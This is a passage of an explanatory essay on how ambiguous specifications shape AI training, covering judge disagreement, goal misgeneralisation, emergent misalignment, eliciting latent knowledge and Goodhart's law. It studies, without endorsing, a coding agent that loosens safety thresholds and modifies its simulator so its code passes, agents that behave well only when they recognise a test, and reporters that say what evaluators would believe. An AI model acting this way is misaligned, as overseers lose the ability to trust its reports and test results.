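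Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial language models that rated toxicity on Civil Comments. The judge that scored highest on ordinary agreement performed 34% worse than the judge they selected by accounting for every answer that raters found reasonable. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), reports a largest difference of 31%. That version covers nine models and eleven rating tasks, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for software developers.

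Asking raters for every reasonable answer reveals more about their views, but not which answer the designer wants. In the example, the developer learns that 60% of people are torn but still has to decide what the moderator should do with such a comment.

### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Models have defaults for whatever an instruction does not mention, and these are often what its writer wanted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models met 41.1% of unstated requirements. This is consistent with the error floor, which limits what a learner can guarantee, not how often its guesses are right.

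However, when the model or the wording changed, prompts that left the model to guess requirements were twice as likely to produce worse results as prompts that stated them, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Anahtarci's paraphrase had a similar effect on Qwen. A developer who is satisfied with a prompt after testing it may therefore be relying on a default that the next version of the model does not have.

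Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement did not consistently help. Models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once, and requirements can conflict. Standard tools for optimising prompts also helped little, but a method that took the requirements into account improved performance by 4.8% on average.

Stating a requirement can remove an ambiguity without correcting the model's behaviour. If a prompt specifies the broad reading and the model doesn't follow it, the designer's target is clear, so something other than ambiguity caused the error.

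### Specifications of model behaviour

AI developers write much longer instructions for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that such documents do not settle.

Researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversation, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the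 researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement between companies could mean only that they want different things, so Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were all trained to follow the Model Spec. Three models judged whether the answers complied with it. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. The table gives the majority verdicts for 1,000 scenarios of each kind. An answer fails if the judges find it non-compliant or cannot tell.

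| Verdict on the five answers | Random scenarios | All twelve models disagree strongly | OpenAI's models disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row often reflects a conflict within the document. One clause tells models to assume that users have good intentions, and others restrict information that could be dangerous. If a researcher asks for risky but useful information, helping violates the restrictions and refusing violates the assumption of good intentions. No behaviour satisfies every clause, so each reading needs a rule for which clause takes priority.

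The verdicts in the top row miss a less visible difference between answers. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous area asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges marked every answer "compliant". This does no harm if OpenAI has no preference between the two kinds of refusal. If it prefers the helpful kind, a model trained on such verdicts could not learn that preference, because both kinds receive the same verdict.

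The judges also disagreed with each other. Of the 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 48.1%, OpenAI's o3 failed 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, compared with the 51% to 54% expected if they had failed answers at random at the same rates.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the conflicting verdicts to different interpretations of the document rather than to oversight. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. Both judges applied the same requirement of factual accuracy, but o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

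The researchers designed the scenarios to be hard, so these rates don't show how often the Model Spec is ambiguous in everyday use. The five models also differ in size and ability, so one may fail where another succeeds even if the text is clear. Agreement doesn't prove that the text is clear either. Anahtarci points out that judges with a shared habit can agree completely, as Qwen agreed with itself under the paraphrase.

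According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over how to rank a model's answers when principles conflict or leave a case open. The developer may never have approved the choices they make.

### Whether harm can be fully specified

Longer documents with more examples could close some of these gaps. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no document could close all of them. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H(O) is the uncertainty about what is truly harmful, O, before anyone reads the specification S. The *mutual information* I(O; S) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that, whenever harm is defined outside the specification,

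I(O; S) < H(O).

The proof is a short sketch. Because harm is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would contain this information, which is a contradiction.

The proof depends on what "external" means. If it means only that something other than the document determines what is harmful, the first step does not follow. Suppose that the designer of the moderator is equally likely to mean the literal and the broad reading, and nothing else is uncertain. H(O) is then 1 bit. The original instruction removes none of this uncertainty, but a sentence saying that sarcastic attacks are toxic removes all of it, so I(O; S) is also 1 bit. The designer's intention is as external to the document as it was before. If "external" instead means that the document can never contain all the information, the proof assumes its conclusion.

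Young also argues from the many meanings of words like "harm". An AI system for medical triage might have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. "Minimise harm" could mean reducing the total or protecting whoever is worst off. But the hospital can settle this ambiguity too, by saying which it means. An instruction that has several possible meanings at first need not still have several once the specification is complete.

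A specification is incomplete if any uncertainty remains after reading it, and that uncertainty is exactly H(O) − I(O; S). Anahtarci cites Young's result in this weaker, conditional form, which leaves open whether a given document has such a gap. A gap can also be too small to matter.

Young suggests measuring the gap in practice by using people's disagreement about harm as H(O). If disagreement over 1,000 triage cases amounts to 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, the gap is 0.4 bits. However, people can disagree about a case on which the hospital has a settled policy, or all agree on something the hospital does not want. The measure therefore works only if the target is defined by what people in general think.

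The argument is more convincing about the future. Young mentions that people may come to recognise kinds of harm that nobody listed, such as emotional harm caused by robots. A document cannot settle cases by a standard that does not exist yet. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any specification for a system that acts in an open-ended world, but it depends on values and circumstances changing, not on a theorem about entropy. The argument is weak for a narrow task with a fixed rule.

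### How much a prompt can convey

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a floor from more explicit premises. A user has one of K equally likely tasks in mind and describes it in a prompt. After the model has processed the prompt, at most B bits of information about the task remain. The tasks are also far enough apart that no single interpretation of a prompt can serve two of them with an average loss below δ. If a share α of all requests come from this family of tasks, the expected loss is at least

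αδ × (1 − (B + 1)/log₂K),

or zero if this is negative. The formula is another use of Fano's inequality, which Cao applied to human feedback.

The floor is small if the tasks are nearly interchangeable, because δ is then small. It is positive only if B is less than log₂K − 1, which means that the prompt conveys too little to pick out the task. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle carry about 1,560 bits, enough to distinguish more tasks than anyone could list. Real prompts convey far less about the task, because users leave things out and models don't use everything they receive. Whether there is a floor in practice therefore depends on how much the model learns about the task from the prompt.

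Mguni and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot make a language model a universal problem solver, because for any fixed B one can imagine a family of tasks large enough to exceed it. Prompts could still be sufficient for every task that people actually have. The conclusion also does not apply to a choice between two readings, because Fano's bound is always zero for two tasks.

Mguni and colleagues illustrate the limit with a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity can be anything from 0 to 1, each point on the scale covers a range of 0.1. The best guess is the middle of that range, which is typically off by about 0.03, and data from more patients cannot reduce this error. A hundred-point scale would make the typical error ten times smaller if patients could use it accurately.

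The second error floor comes instead from restrictions on the answers a model can give. A developer might forbid a medical model from giving a probability above 60% that a case is urgent. If the right figure is 90%, the model's answer will be at least 30 percentage points too low, even if it interprets the request correctly. Clarifying the prompt would not reduce this error, because the restriction would still apply.

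## How learners choose between equally good fits

The error floor limits what a learner can guarantee across all the candidate targets, but it does not predict what a particular learner will do. If a moderator's training comments include no sarcasm, their labels fit the literal and the broad reading equally well. The moderator will still label the next sarcastic comment, and the label it chooses depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well.

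### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Examining more emeralds before the date would not change that. The first emerald examined after the date will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

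"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but this depends on the language. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. That rule selects "green", but because of the history of the word, not because of anything about emeralds. (Simplicity had the same weakness as a guide to what an irrational person wants.)

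### Averages over every possible target

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend the point from two hypotheses to all of them. Suppose a moderator has finished training and three new comments arrive, each either toxic or safe, so there are eight possible ways to label them. Whatever the moderator predicts for a comment, it is wrong in four of the eight. Its error averaged over all eight is therefore 50%, and a moderator that does the opposite of what its training suggests has the same average error. A learner can beat 50% on some targets only by doing worse than 50% on others.

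No learner can therefore do well on new cases without favouring some targets in advance. Some learners can still do better than others in practice, because the average gives the same weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. With a thousand new comments, fewer than one labelling in a billion would agree with any given rule on at least 60% of them. People don't want a moderation policy with no pattern, so a learner that favours the kinds of rules they do want can do much better than chance.

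The D/2 floor is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it requires only two targets, and both can be sensible. A bias towards sensible policies would rule out the coin-toss labellings but not the literal and broad readings.

### Equal accuracy, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much can depend on chance when the data don't determine which model is learned. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training.

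| Test images | Average accuracy | Typical spread between copies (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's accuracy on standard images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Two copies with nearly the same score disagreed on 16% of the standard images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects shown in varied settings and positions. A larger classifier that had first trained on far more images was much more accurate, but its copies still varied in accuracy by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

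D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from cases in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions in training, so every well-trained copy should make the same mistake. When copies diverge, the training data do not single out one of their rules. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease diverged in this way, with accuracy that varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

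Here the designers know the right answers, so they can label some images from the new camera and keep the copy that does best on them. The designer of the moderator would first have to decide what counts as toxic.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained on ambiguous rewards may remain skilful in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent had to run from left to right past enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the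 right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

An agent can fail in this way and still collect the coin in most levels. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

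A few training levels in which the two goals conflicted were enough to change the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, their agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and its agent learned to find coins anywhere.

In mazes, it took more evidence to overcome an agent's bias. An agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, the agent still used the location as a guide until that region was quite large. Its bias towards the corner persisted even though the rewards now fitted the goal of reaching the cheese better than the goal of reaching the corner.

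In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, which the agent could not have learned from the training rewards.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent can achieve it more often. In one of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

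A different algorithm can produce a different goal. The experimenters in *CoinRun* also trained an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, though it received no reward information from them. This agent generalised to pursuing the coin. In those levels, it could at least observe that the coin was not always at the right-hand end. If the designer had wanted the agent to reach the end, however, this agent would have been the one that misgeneralised.

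An agent that misses the coin might be unable to find its way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the substitute goal in levels where it conflicts with the true goal. Agents that did badly on the true goal still did well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills.

### Language models with two possible motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar experiment with language models that assign trading runs to ships' crews in an invented world. A model could follow a charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and never mentions cost, or it could maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, then tested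 them on cases where the motives conflict.

Before this fine-tuning, some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Developers call this stage *midtraining*. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Midtraining documents | Choice measured | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour the other motive |
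|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Maximises profit | 92% | 46% |

The third column shows the effect of inductive bias. The fine-tuning data fit both motives equally well, and the text the model had read earlier determined which one it followed.

In the last column, 2% of the examples were enough to undo the effect of midtraining, but they also ended the ambiguity. For the model that had read about the charter, all 8,192 examples now fitted the profit motive, and 164 of them contradicted the charter. Baines and colleagues treat this result as a sign that the effect is brittle, but a few conflicting examples can cancel even a strong initial bias. Suppose a learner starts out believing that the charter is a million times more probable than the profit motive, and each conflicting example is twice as probable if the motive is profit. Twenty such examples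 would cancel its initial confidence. A bias strong enough to withstand 164 of them would also be hard for a designer to correct. The result is still worrying, because 2% of real training data may well consist of mistakes that all favor the same unintended motive.

The training method matters as well as the data. With another model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control when the researchers fine-tuned on worked examples, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the models tended to favour profit regardless of the documents they had seen. In a version where the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, but still chose the cheapest crew.

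In a further test, every example followed the charter, but the examples involved only five of its seven clauses. They therefore fitted "follow these five clauses" and "follow the charter" equally well. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had read documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

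Most of these results come from one training run per condition and a single invented task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can also leave it unclear how widely a lesson applies. Thousands of examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be harmful". Models fine-tuned on such examples sometimes give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

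In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found they could predict where this would happen. They took 822 user prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully and measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model was from the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for malice. The further a prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts, the less malicious the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

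The −0.73 comes from each network's most predictive layer, and the automated scores correlated with human ones at about 0.6, so the measurement is rough. Still, the result suggests that what a model learns generalizes according to what the original model already represents as similar. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

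Which examples a learner treats as similar can depend on features no designer would consider relevant. When Li and colleagues rewrote training data in another format, such as by turning bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

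Chance seems to matter less here than it did for the image classifiers. According to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the researchers tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset. None produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but was better aligned on other topics. A narrower solution may exist, but these ordinary variations in training did not lead to it.

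### Two reporters

In some cases, the unintended reading of the feedback is to report what people would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor works out what a security camera will show after a given plan is carried out, and its reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they know the answers.

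At least two reporters would give all the right answers in training. A *direct translator* works out what is happening from the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and no viewer could tell, the translator would answer "no" when asked whether the diamond was still there, and the simulator would answer "yes". Training on more easy questions would not separate the two, and people cannot reliably label the hard ones.

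Including difficult questions anyway can make matters worse. If people label 1,000 questions and are fooled on 20, the translator's answers will contradict 20 labels, while the simulator's will match all 1,000. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that is optimal under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Consistent with this result, an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate.

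Friedl and colleagues also prove that training may still produce a simulator when all the training feedback is correct, if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and it would then approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

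This second theorem applies to training methods that do not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real methods do favor some agents, because they have inductive biases. The theorem therefore shows that feedback alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not rule out that feedback combined with some inductive bias could.

### Whether simplicity favours the honest reporter

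Christiano and colleagues looked for a bias that would reliably select the translator. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it may favor the translator only when the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, and its size is fixed. A translator only has to locate the relevant concepts in the predictor, but it may have to grow as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, a rule for finding "the diamond" among them could be very long. With invented numbers, the simulator might take a million bits in every case, while the translator takes 100,000 bits for a small predictor and five million for a huge one. A preference for simplicity would then select the honest translator for the small predictor but the simulator for the huge one.

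The table gives this argument and two others from the report. In each case, training would penalise reporters for the feature in the first column.

| Penalised feature | Why the translator might have less of it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs no model of a person | Finding human concepts in a huge predictor may be more complex than modelling a person |
| Computing time | The predictor has already worked out the facts, so the translator can look them up | People's reasoning about the training questions may be quick to imitate, while a search through a huge predictor is slow |
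| Reliance on the predicted video | The facts are available before the predictor works out what the camera will show | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |

Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this idea. A simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary with the state without being informative.

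These counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case and found some of their counterexamples weaker than others. They thought a cleverly chosen set of questions might still give the translator a large enough advantage in computing time. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in every case.

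### Whether pretrained models favour what people mean

Language models learn from human writing before fine-tuning, so they already have some grasp of what people usually want. If a model already represents the intended goal before fine-tuning, adopting it may be easier than building a strange alternative. Several results support this. Yang and colleagues found that models met many of the requirements that prompts left out. Documents about the charter steered a model's choices in 90% of conflicts. The predictability of emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning builds on concepts the model already has.

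But a model that has learned to predict human writing is also good at predicting what people will say and approve of, which is what a human simulator has to do. Christiano and colleagues worried that, as language models improve, it will become less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict a person's. Pretraining makes both reporters easier to learn, and it isn't obvious which one it helps more.

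A learner can also understand a goal without pursuing it. The model that considered the charter's rules before choosing the cheapest crew could evidently retrieve at least some of them. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model that had read about the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but followed it in only 13% of conflicts.

A model that always acted on the usual meaning would still give some designers the wrong moderator. The evidence so far supports relying on a pretrained model's defaults more for ordinary requests than for unusual goals or questions on which people's judgement is unreliable.

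### Tests that two systems both pass

An evaluator testing a finished system faces the same ambiguity the learner did. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two systems behave alike on everything a test covers, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The reasoning is the same as for a target-blind channel, with test results in place of labels.

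The theorem assumes that two such systems exist, so it does not show that any actual model behaves badly outside its tests. Testing is still useful, because it can find failures and a pass rules out every system that would have failed. The remaining systems form an identified set, which may contain both safe and unsafe systems.

The set of equally good fits is harder to shrink when a system can recognise a test. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. Both would pass even a million tests with guardrails, but a few tests without them would expose the second agent.

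Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between testing and use. If I is the information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I). In the lava example, I is about 0.22 if tests and real use are equally common, so the distance is at most about 0.66. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever there are no guardrails has a distance of 0.5. Making tests look more like real use lowers the limit, but this is difficult when evaluators cannot test the situations that matter most, such as those involving code too complex for anyone to check.

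The crew-assignment models are a real example of the problem. When Baines and colleagues asked them about the charter in ordinary conversation, the model that followed it in 90% of conflicts with profit gave much the same answers as the one that followed it in 13%. The models differed clearly on assignments where the charter and profit conflicted, but the researchers knew to test these because they had built the ambiguity themselves.

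An evaluator who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to maximise the number of patients who recover. It has learned how well each treatment works for its current patients. The new patients also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows what follows from two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

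| Patients | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients, according to either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit everything the evaluator has observed, including how recovery varies with blood pressure, so the evaluator can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

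The observations still limit how far apart the two treatments can be. Two fifths of current patients already have healthy blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Among them, B cures all and A cures half, which contributes 20 percentage points to B's overall lead. For the other three fifths, the AI might believe anything from A curing everyone and B no one to the reverse, so B's overall lead can be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. If nine tenths of patients already had healthy blood pressure, the range would be only 20 points wide. The evaluator could then rule out one treatment whenever the other's lead among the patients with known outcomes contributed more than 10 points to its overall lead.

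## Goodhart's law under unresolved ambiguity

Optimisation can turn a small disagreement mass D into a large loss because it searches for the highest-scoring cases, which may be the ones on which the candidate targets disagree.

Suppose a writing assistant drafts replies to comments. Its proxy is the literal reading of what makes a good reply, but the designer meant the broad reading. For 99% of drafts, both readings give the same value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other 1% are witty, sarcastic attacks, which have a value of 1.1 under the literal reading and 0 under the broad one. In *best-of-n sampling*, a common way to optimise, the assistant writes n drafts and posts the one with the highest proxy value. It therefore posts an attack whenever at least one draft is an attack, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

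| Drafts per reply | Chance of posting an attack | Average score (literal reading) | Average true value (broad reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

With ten drafts, optimisation helps under both readings, so an early test would look reassuring. The true value peaks at ten drafts and then collapses, while the score keeps rising.

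More labels from a target-blind channel would not change the 1%. If information from elsewhere cut it to 0.1%, the assistant would still post an attack 63% of the time when choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 100. The damage also depends on where the disputed cases fall in the ranking. If the attacks' literal scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, like those of other drafts, the assistant would post an attack 1% of the time, however many drafts it chose from.

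### Whether more data would help

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. The last column of the table applies this section's question to each.

| Kind | How the link breaks | Example | Would more data of the same kind cure it? |
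|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly noise | A draft scores well because its rater was in a good mood | Yes, if the noise averages out |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at high scores | A wind gauge reads too low in storms | Only if the relationship at ordinary scores continues at high ones |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal | Windmills slow the wind that their planners measured | No |
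| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | No |

In the regressional case, suppose that a score is the goal plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread. A draft that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. Asking more raters about each draft averages out the noise from their moods, but not the noise from a quality nobody asked them about.

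Extremal effects have two possible causes. A learner may have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, which more data and a richer curve can help correct. Or the relationship may change beyond some point, as with the wind gauge, and then no number of readings in moderate winds will reveal the problem. The sarcastic attacks are also an extremal effect, since they take over the top of the ranking.

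Causal effects call for data from interventions. Years of wind records do not show how a hundred windmills would change the wind, but building a few and measuring again might. Adversarial effects start only when people learn that the measure matters, so data from before then cannot contain them.

### Known errors in the measure

Some Goodhart effects involve no ambiguity. A teacher who raises pupils' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, although everyone knows what the grades were for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

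The grid example has only one candidate target, so nobody needs to ask the operator whether the agent did what was intended. The agent exploited a gap between that target and the measure, and locking the simulator would help. In the writing assistant example, securing the scoring software would not help, because the software correctly applies a reading that the designer didn't mean.

### Proxies that can never mislead

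An incomplete proxy would still be safe if a higher score never meant a worse result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when such proxies exist. It calls a proxy and a target *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must commit to a fixed set of rooms, because any set that earns more proxy reward than another is worth at least as much to the owner.

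This is no longer true if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose it switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic nine days out of ten. The average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.9, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.9.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove the general result that, if the robot may follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The proof is simplest for a robot that can choose randomly between two policies at the start. If neither reward is constant, an unhackable pair must share a best policy and a worst policy, so we can rescale both rewards to give the best a return of 1 and the worst a return of 0. Suppose some other policy has a return of 0.3 under the proxy and 0.5 under the target. Following the best policy with probability 40% and the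 worst otherwise gives a return of 0.4 under both. Switching from the other policy to this mixture raises the proxy return and lowers the target return, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore give every policy the same rescaled return under both rewards.

The result still holds if the robot considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, every target has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the target.

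A proxy is therefore hackable whenever an unresolved reading would change the ranking of policies. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping are not hackable with respect to each other, because they rank all policies from a given start in the same way. The definition is strict, so hackability doesn't predict harm. A proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair even if the proxy misranks only policies that no training process would find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention the possibility that a robot could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would make the pair hackable, but it is no reason to worry, since its proxy reward would be low and its true reward high.

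### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy may omit something valuable because that thing never varied in the data. A reader of *All I know is Goodhart*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, gives an example with two goods, x and y. The true utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10 while x has varied between 1 and 4. The data fit "only x matters" just as well, so someone adopts x as the proxy. Both goods draw on the same resources, which limit x + y to 20. At the start, x is 2 and the utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resources and increases the utility to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one, and when x reaches 20 the utility has fallen to 20.

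If y had been worth 0.5 per unit instead of 2, going all the way to 20 would have been the right choice. The records cannot show which value is correct, because y was the same throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general theorem about proxies that omit some of the attributes that determine utility. In one of their examples, a website recommends content, and utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Limited space and attention keep the sum of the squares of these four attributes at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path of optimisation from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

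| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

By the theorem, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below a given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table none can, so utility never drops below 14.1. Second, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to make this true.

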